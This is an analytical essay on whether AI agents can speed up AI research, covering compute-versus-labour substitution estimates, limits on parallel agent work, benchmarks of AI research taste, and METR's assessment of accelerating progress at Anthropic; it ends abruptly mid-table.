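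We can instead count experiments. A frontier experiment now uses 64 times as much compute, and compute is a quarter of its earlier price, so each experiment costs 16 times as much. The company still runs the same number of them, which leaves each researcher with a quarter as many. The 16-fold price increase has therefore reduced experiments per researcher by a factor of 4, which is the square root of 16, so σ is 0.5.

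Either way, the company spends four times as much on compute per researcher. If compute has become cheap, the company seems to be readily substituting it for people. If experiments have become expensive, it seems to be paying more because they have no substitute. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier model, which data on prices and staff can't show.

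The gap between the models persisted when Whitfill and Wu changed the data or the method.

| Data or method | σ in the baseline model | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

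The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar. However, the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would mean that extra labour eventually reaches a limit, though the margin of error includes 1. The baseline model is therefore less certain than the headline figure suggests.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The baseline uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

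One problem with the second model is that it treats research compute as a fixed share of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes unless x does. OpenAI and Anthropic increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. They would have had no reason to hire more researchers if the number of experiments was constant and researchers and experiments were needed in fixed proportions. Some of the new staff did no research, but the number of useful experiments probably grew too, either because researchers learned more from small tests or because research took a growing share of compute. The one-third figure is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs in 2024, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. Using the wrong share would affect σ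 only if the true share changed over time.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

The two estimates lead to very different predictions for a developer whose research labour grows tenfold while its compute stays fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 2.58 gives 4.6 times as much research output. The extra researchers would design each experiment more carefully, get more out of old results, and use many small tests to decide which large ones to run.

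With a σ of zero, output does not change, because the developer runs the same experiments as before and nine tenths of its research labour adds nothing. Even if errors in the data mean that σ is really 0.3, output rises by only about a third. Under the square-root rule, output would be 3.2 times as high.

In the second case, buying more chips would help only if a developer's experiment compute grew faster than the size of its largest training runs. If both doubled, the developer could still run only the same number of frontier experiments as before.

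Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. They call the evidence mixed on whether experiments do have to grow this way.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

For the smaller gains that developers report today, σ matters less than the weights on labour and compute. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt set out a rule for converting one into the other in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

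pace of algorithmic progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs are measured relative to their starting levels, and the uplift is serial. Greenblatt trusts the rule only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

Kwa uses it to estimate that a developer needs about a 3.5-fold researcher uplift to double the pace of its research and development, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Greenblatt's own post appears to give a weaker effect, with a fourfold uplift making AI progress only 1.75 times as fast, which would imply an exponent of about 0.40.

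Greenblatt explains the difference in the post's appendix. The exponent of 0.55 applies to algorithmic progress, which a fourfold uplift makes about 2.15 times as fast. But Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which researchers cannot speed up by working faster. Overall progress is therefore roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

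| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.83 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 3.5 times | 2.7 times |

The first row is Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April 2026, and the second is Kwa's simplest estimate, based on the company's code output. Kwa compares the 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold for concern, a doubling of the overall pace of its progress. If that pace includes the gains from larger training runs, the right figure under Greenblatt's assumptions is 5.3, and Anthropic was further from the threshold than Kwa's comparison suggests.

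Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Greenblatt takes this to mean a roughly 40-fold uplift and is very sceptical of that figure. With the same two-thirds share for algorithms, it would imply an exponent on labour of only about 0.25. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the uplift needed would then range from 21-fold at 0.3 to 3.7-fold at 0.7. In a separate model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the uplift needed is about 8-fold. Nobody has measured the exponent, so even a perfect measurement of researcher uplift would leave its effect on the pace of progress very uncertain.

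The rule also implies that much of an acceleration can come from chips. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6. If a developer's compute grew eightfold while its researcher uplift reached 3.5, its research would go about 5.1 times as fast. The extra chips would contribute a factor of 2.5 and the agents a factor of 2.

Agents also use chips that could run experiments. Under Greenblatt's exponents, a developer that moves a fifth of its experiment compute to agents speeds up research only if they raise its effective labour by more than 20%. If it moves half, the increase must exceed 76%. If research needs labour and experiment compute in fixed proportions, and no experiment compute is spare, any such move would slow research, however good the agents were.

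### Ways around a shortage of compute

The most promising way around the limit is to learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, doubling x helps a developer with a fixed number of chips as much as doubling its experiment compute. If artificial researchers can find better ways to predict large results from small ones, extra labour can replace compute even if σ is zero.

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods. But a single improvement would not be enough for a developer whose frontier models keep growing. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth continued while experiment compute stayed the same, x would have to improve four- to fivefold every year to keep the number of useful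 experiments constant.

Developers could also waste fewer chips. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Agents could catch a bug before it ruins a run, or start the next job at night. Suppose that they raised the share of experiment compute that does useful work from 40% to 60%. That would be equivalent to 50% more chips, and Greenblatt's rule would turn it into about 20% faster algorithmic progress. (The percentages are invented, since developers don't publish how much they waste.)

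More efficient training may not let a developer run more tests. An improvement that halves the compute needed to train any model also halves the compute needed for a small test, but it lets the developer train a better frontier model with the same chips. If tests have to scale with that model, the developer can still run only as many as before.

Compute might severely limit some parts of research but hardly limit others, because some research needs few compute-heavy experiments. A developer can check whether new code runs faster by timing it, without training a large model to the end. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with work of this kind, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which take a lot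 of compute to test.

### What researchers would give up for agents

OpenAI asked its research staff in a survey what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of a team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, which gives a rough idea of how they value compute relative to colleagues.

If both answers are right, losing 30% of compute does as much harm as losing 40% of the people. A Cobb-Douglas rule whose exponents add up to 1 fits this if the exponents are about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour. Those exponents would mean that compute matters somewhat more than Greenblatt assumes and that agents make a team's research about 23% faster. The calculation treats the two medians as if they came from one person, and small changes in either would shift the exponents noticeably.

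The answers show that typical researchers consider agents worth a substantial amount of compute. If compute alone limited their teams, keeping agents would not be worth giving up any of it, so the answers suggest that compute is not the only constraint.

But it is unclear whether a team's compute included the chips that ran its agents. A team that loses 30% of its chips for three months can also postpone its largest experiments and analyse existing results, but it could not do that for years. It would drop its least promising experiments first, so respondents may have been thinking of compute that added little to their work.

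The survey also cannot reveal σ, because it concerns moderate changes from the present situation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers would give 1.33 times the output if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.47 times if it is 2.58. Few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, the answers would be 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, which are easier to distinguish, but managers would find such a large increase much harder to imagine.

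An experiment would be more reliable. Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a developer could vary the amount of agent labour instead.

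## Whether many agents can replace a few exceptional researchers

When chips limit how many experiments a developer can run, its choice of experiments matters more. Some people therefore think that frontier AI research mainly lacks good judgement. Even if agents wrote all the code and watched every training run, a developer with poor judgement would still use most of its compute on ideas that don't work. Cunningham and colleagues include a "lack of taste" in agents among the reasons why a shortage of human labour might slow progress. In that case, each additional agent would contribute less than the one before.

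### Quality and quantity

Epoch AI illustrates this view with a developer that has enough chips to run ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good one gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they get the same two insights and the developer has no chips for an eleventh experiment.

The example depends on the very good researchers all having the same insights. If each instead learned from a random two of the ten experiments, two of them together would learn from 3.6 on average, more than the exceptional researcher, and five would learn from 6.7. Having more researchers can therefore make up for lower individual quality when they notice different things, but not when they all miss the same ones.

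Epoch AI also describes an "apple-picking" model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which researchers search independently and find new ideas at a rate proportional to the number of discoverable ideas left. If one researcher finds 20% of the ideas that people of that quality can find, ten find 89% and twenty find 99%. Another thousand would add almost nothing, while a slightly better researcher might reach ideas that none of the others could. Epoch AI notes that real researchers can coordinate and differ from one another, so the model probably exaggerates how fast the gains from adding researchers shrink.

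Exceptional researchers can also get by with fewer experiments. In what the industry calls a "yolo run", a researcher relies on intuition to make many ambitious changes to a training run at once, where most people would test each change separately. As a hypothetical example, suppose a run combines ten changes and any bad one spoils it. A researcher who is right about each change 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of such runs, and one who is right 98% of the time succeeds in 82%. A small advantage in judgement can save a lot of compute.

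### What parallel work loses

Even with plenty of chips, ten researchers rarely produce ten times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists often describe this loss with an exponent, λ (lambda):

output = (number of workers)^λ

If λ is 0.5, ten times the workers give about 3.2 times the output. The loss is much larger at lower values of λ, especially with the very large numbers of agents that developers might one day run.

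| λ | Output with 10 times the workers | Output with a million times the workers | Workers needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000,000 times | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 16 times | 32 times as many |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 4 times | 1,024 times as many |

This loss comes on top of any shortage of compute. Greenblatt's rule for converting researcher uplift into algorithmic progress assumes the uplift is serial, as if everyone worked faster. If λ is 0.5, having ten times as many researchers is equivalent to everyone working only 3.2 times as fast, and under the rule, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast on the same chips.

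Optimistic models are built on far better returns. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that additional researchers might duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to split up the most valuable work. But they assume that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4, meaning that each member of a larger team contributes more.

An exponent also implies that enough workers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A project can use only so much research effort at any moment.

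Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If testing an idea takes 20 experiments in a row and each lasts two weeks, the work takes 40 weeks with one agent or a million. Second, agents have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Better tools can raise the limit, but developing them is also a research problem. Trammell concludes that full automation would lead to lasting acceleration only if the ability to coordinate agents improved fast enough as their numbers grew.

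Coordinating agents may be much easier than coordinating people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over from people. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In Epoch AI's example, copies of one agent would probably find the same two insights. Agents now think much more alike than people do, though developers could eventually train them to differ from one another more than people do.

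### Solving problems faster and solving harder ones

In October 2026, Naam reviewed experiments with teams of agents. More agents clearly help solve many problems faster, but on problems that are too hard for one agent, Naam found that the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

Naam's clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If each increase adds five points to a test score, going from ten agents to 10,000 adds 15 points, and going from ten to a billion adds 40. Naam compares the experimental results with the assumptions of optimistic models for 100 agents, then extends both to a billion, where they differ by many orders of magnitude. This extrapolates very far from data that Naam admits are limited. If a test has a maximum score, the curve also has to flatten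 eventually, regardless of how well the agents could do on harder problems.

Repeated attempts show how the two kinds of gain differ. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of solving it at least once. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero because no agent has the necessary idea. Each attempt also has to take few resources to make and check, but in AI research an attempt can require a training run.

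The most impressive result from a large team of agents so far is OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours, or about 100 years of combined running time. Naam objects that this doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 100 agents, and then to 1,000.

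Naam also argues that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain the feedback loop, assuming that each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Each doubling of the workforce adds only a fixed amount to the pace of research, which eventually can't keep up with the research needed. But progress could speed up considerably first. For example, if each doubling of the workforce added half of the original pace, and each doubling of efficiency needed 20% more research than the last, the fourth and fifth doublings of efficiency would each take about 31% less time than the first. Doublings wouldn't take longer than the first until the eleventh, and by then efficiency would have risen about 1,000-fold. These numbers are invented and rather generous. If each doubling of the workforce added only a tenth of the original pace, progress would slow from the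 start.

In one experiment, having too many agents made teams perform worse. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested teams on a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report, teams of 16 did best. Smaller teams couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that teams of different AI models did better than teams of a single model, which fits Trammell's point about identical copies. But the game requires at least 85% of the agents to agree. Researchers don't need that much agreement, since rival camps can each test their own idea if there are enough chips.

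Agents may also be getting better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many earlier systems relied on elaborate prompts to coordinate their agents. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to pursue goals together. The article suggests that large teams could become a new way to turn compute into better performance, at least up to a point, but that they may be prone to groupthink. Experiments on agents without this training could therefore understate what newer teams can do.

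Trammell proposes a direct test in which a developer gives larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, for a fixed period. The developer could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

### Engineering and ideas

Many top researchers in the industry expect AI to be better than them at their jobs within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks they are extrapolating from a huge acceleration in engineering. He agrees that models will become superhuman at programming large clusters of chips. This will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to dramatically change the nature of the models.

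Much engineering work has a clear measure of success, such as how many tokens a chip processes per second or how much an answer costs. Agents can keep trying changes until that measure improves, but ideas have no such measure. Lambert notes that the best researchers today are known for implementing their ideas in complex infrastructure and making them work at scale. As agents take over that work, he expects good ideas to become much more valuable relative to good execution.

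Lambert still thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least for choosing data and designing models of the current kind. That is a large part of what frontier developers do, so he disagrees with the optimists mostly about whether such work can lead to a fundamentally different kind of AI.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a similar divide across AI as a whole. Their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Narayanan had drawn a practical conclusion that July in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote in which he advised machine-learning researchers to build skills that complement AI, along with taste and judgement.

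OpenAI's success rates only partly fit this divide. Its agents did much better at analysis than at writing code to run and serve models, even though the speed of such code is easy to measure.

### Tests of AI judgement

The essay *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). Most tests of AI's research judgement measure tactical taste.

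Anthropic tested whether models could make better individual research decisions than its researchers. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude had investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. From these it picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 moments, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

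Many alternatives look good beside a choice that is known to have gone wrong, so Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten is a detour, the two rates together imply that the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 24% of the time. That figure would pass 50% only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours.

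A model like this could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers can tell when its suggestion is better than theirs. The test did not measure whether a model can choose a problem or plan a whole series of experiments, because people had already chosen the investigations and the model supplied only one step.

Anthropic's agents had more freedom in a project on AI safety. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%.

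The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. If each of the two people worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked ten times as many hours. The project therefore doesn't compare equal effort, but it shows that many hours of agent labour can beat far fewer hours of human labour, which is useful when agent labour costs about $22 an hour. It also doesn't test strategic taste, because people chose the problem and the scoring rule. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which a researcher with good taste might have foreseen.

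Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen them. A similar task, which they published as an example, is to choose 500 million tokens of training data from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The model or person being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

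Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed, on average, less than half as much chip time to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as compute-efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

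Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. So the models have mostly become faster at reaching a given result.

Opus 5.5 beat the experts, but it is unclear whether it would beat exceptional researchers. With 24 people and eight tasks, it was compared with the best of only about three human attempts per task. The cost estimate also values the experts' time at $119 an hour, or about $240,000 a year full-time, which is roughly a quarter of typical pay at a frontier developer.

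The tasks also give quick and reliable feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The lower figure also compares the model with experts who knew how their work would be scored. In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score.

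The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Knowing which results to trust is part of research taste, and skipping this check could become expensive when a large training run depends on the result.

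More thinking may partly make up for weaker judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient and cost 53% more to run, although the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. The model searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. This is one way a developer could trade compute between agents and experiments.

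TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which matters for forecasts based on its results. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a model by the AI Futures Project, the model's estimate of the chance that better taste alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI improves at choosing problems as fast as it improves at designing experiments.

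The best evidence on choosing problems comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

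But before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that researchers had made after discussion and felt strongly about, and to 77% when they also kept only pairs with clearly different scores. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. The test also measures only agreement with experts, so it can't show whether the projects they preferred would have succeeded.

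Using many agents to choose between research proposals would help only if the agents made different mistakes. If 101 judges each had a 60% chance of picking the better proposal and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them might do little better than a single copy.

### Whether most progress needs genius

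Anthropic accepts that choosing problems is still mostly human work, but doubts that this will slow progress much. It argues that AI progress rarely comes from "eureka" moments. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at this. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while it does the rest. If setting directions is 5% of the work and the rest takes people no time, each person could direct up to 20 times as much research.

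Some evidence supports the idea that many agents can replace a few exceptional researchers. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much the original code can be improved, so training a real model would not become 52 times as fast.

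TasteVal also suggests that useful work often needs no new invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a component substantially. However, the experts had little reason to try inventing anything, because they had a well-defined task and 40 hours of chip time.

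Incremental research still requires judgement, however, because somebody has to decide which increments to test. Anthropic reports a surge in new ideas and projects among its staff, far more than it can pursue. This makes good judgement more valuable. Suppose the value of proposals follows a bell curve and a developer can test ten. With 20 proposals, it has to pick the best half, and if agents increase the number to 200, it has to pick the best twentieth. The difference in results between a good judge and a poor one is then about 2.6 times as large. Agents that generate proposals but can't rank them would therefore increase the demand for exceptional researchers.

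Rare breakthroughs can also matter more as incremental work gets faster. If agents make that work ten times as fast, the improvements that would have followed a breakthrough over five years arrive in six months. Progress might then slow until the next breakthrough, which is why Naam thinks self-improvement will probably need new conceptual ideas to continue. But a breakthrough may not require a completely new component. If the transformer was largely a combination of known ideas, as Douglas's argument suggests, agents could find the next breakthrough by combining known ideas too. Somebody would still have to recognise it among thousands of other combinations before giving it enough compute to show that it works at scale.

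## Whether AI has sped up the development of AI

If AI relieves the shortage of researchers, better models should arrive sooner. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup. This is the most direct evidence so far on any frontier developer, but outsiders can check only part of it, because Anthropic removed much of the rest before publication.

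### METR's access to Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of what they saw, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in each stage of training, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met them often and collected data for them.

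METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

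### From test scores to a speed-up

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks because models soon get nearly everything right on any single one. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the index compares each model with other language models, so a task counts as hard if models often fail it, regardless of how hard people find it.

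On a graph of models' scores against their dates, the slope of the line is the number of points gained per year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent slope on METR's graph as 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the slope before October 2025, which would make the earlier slope about 15 points a year.

A doubled slope implies much more than twice the yearly gain in training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that doubling a model's training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale, which is uncertain, a slope of 15 points a year is equivalent to making training about 10 times as efficient every year, and a slope of 29 points to making it nearly 90 times as efficient.

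The 1.9 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed among themselves. A large acceleration was surprising on its face because research runs into diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute.

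### How much of the change AI caused

METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before, so it can explain the earlier pace but not the speedup. Faster growth in experiment compute could still have contributed.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain. It also thinks AI's share has grown over time and that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

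Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly assisted people. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers had seen "signs of life". So the doubling, if it was real, happened while people were still directing the work.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster because the company trained them to reason on a large scale, not because AI helped, and that OpenAI got the same benefit a year or so earlier. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because the agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed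 no such break until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a similar factor.

Epoch AI has found a pattern that makes this plausible. Progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, and two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

METR's concession about late 2025 fits nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began, but they disagree about why it continued. METR had seen Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces reasoning models, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this conclusion. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and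 did not see the full version. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic's models began improving faster, but they have to take the cause largely on trust.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, and saw no evidence of a significant one. If experiments had to be nearly as large as frontier training runs and labour could not replace them at all, a shortage of experiment compute should have been easy to find. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident that it found them all.

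### A twelvefold gain and a doubled pace

Anthropic staff who used the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Yet the company's models were improving only twice as fast.

Most of the gap disappears once labour is treated as one input among several. Cotra estimates that better algorithms would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, since the growth of training runs has not sped up. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. Under the square-root rule, labour would have to rise by the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times.

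Cotra also accounts for an effect that simpler conversions leave out, which is that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. At the old pace, hiring and compute growth were enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding more. At the new pace, the difficulty rises faster while the number of people grows at about the same rate, so the uplift from AI has to increase every month to maintain that pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic now needs a 10-fold uplift, although the true figure could be much higher or lower.

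This figure is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. The staff figure comes from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company. Under Greenblatt's rule, which ignores the increasing difficulty, a true twelvefold uplift would make overall progress almost three times as fast.

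The two numbers also cover different periods. The twelvefold gain is for work done in October 2026, while the index measures models that Anthropic finished over the preceding year, and many of those were built when AI helped much less. A model takes months to train and reflects research done before that. If the October gain is even roughly right, some of its effect would not appear in test scores until 2027.

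Cotra's tenfold uplift is serial, and Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Even if research speed rose with the square root of the number of researchers, which is a fairly generous assumption, a tenfold speedup would have required a hundred times as many researchers. If Cotra is right, AI has already sped up Anthropic's research more than a larger supply of human talent could have.

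### How much the result depends on the method

The confidence interval covers chance variation under one way of analysing the scores. When METR tried other reasonable analyses, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the choice of baseline. METR compares the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. Under nostalgebraist's explanation, the baseline was unusually slow because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was not yet benefiting from reasoning models during much of that period.

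Including models from every developer lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make comparing their test scores misleading. METR had this kind of access to only one company, so its estimate cannot show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has also sped up.

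The newest points on the graph belong to models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The company finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times without the latest unreleased models. Adding them raised the estimate only to 1.9, but they matter more for the shape of the curve. Zvi notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at the same rate.

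Mythos began a new family of models above Opus, previously Anthropic's top line. If introducing it produced a one-time jump of several points, that would raise the average for the year without making progress any faster the next year. dprkay redrew METR's graph with various trend lines and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well, while a jump alone does not fit.

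| Method | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
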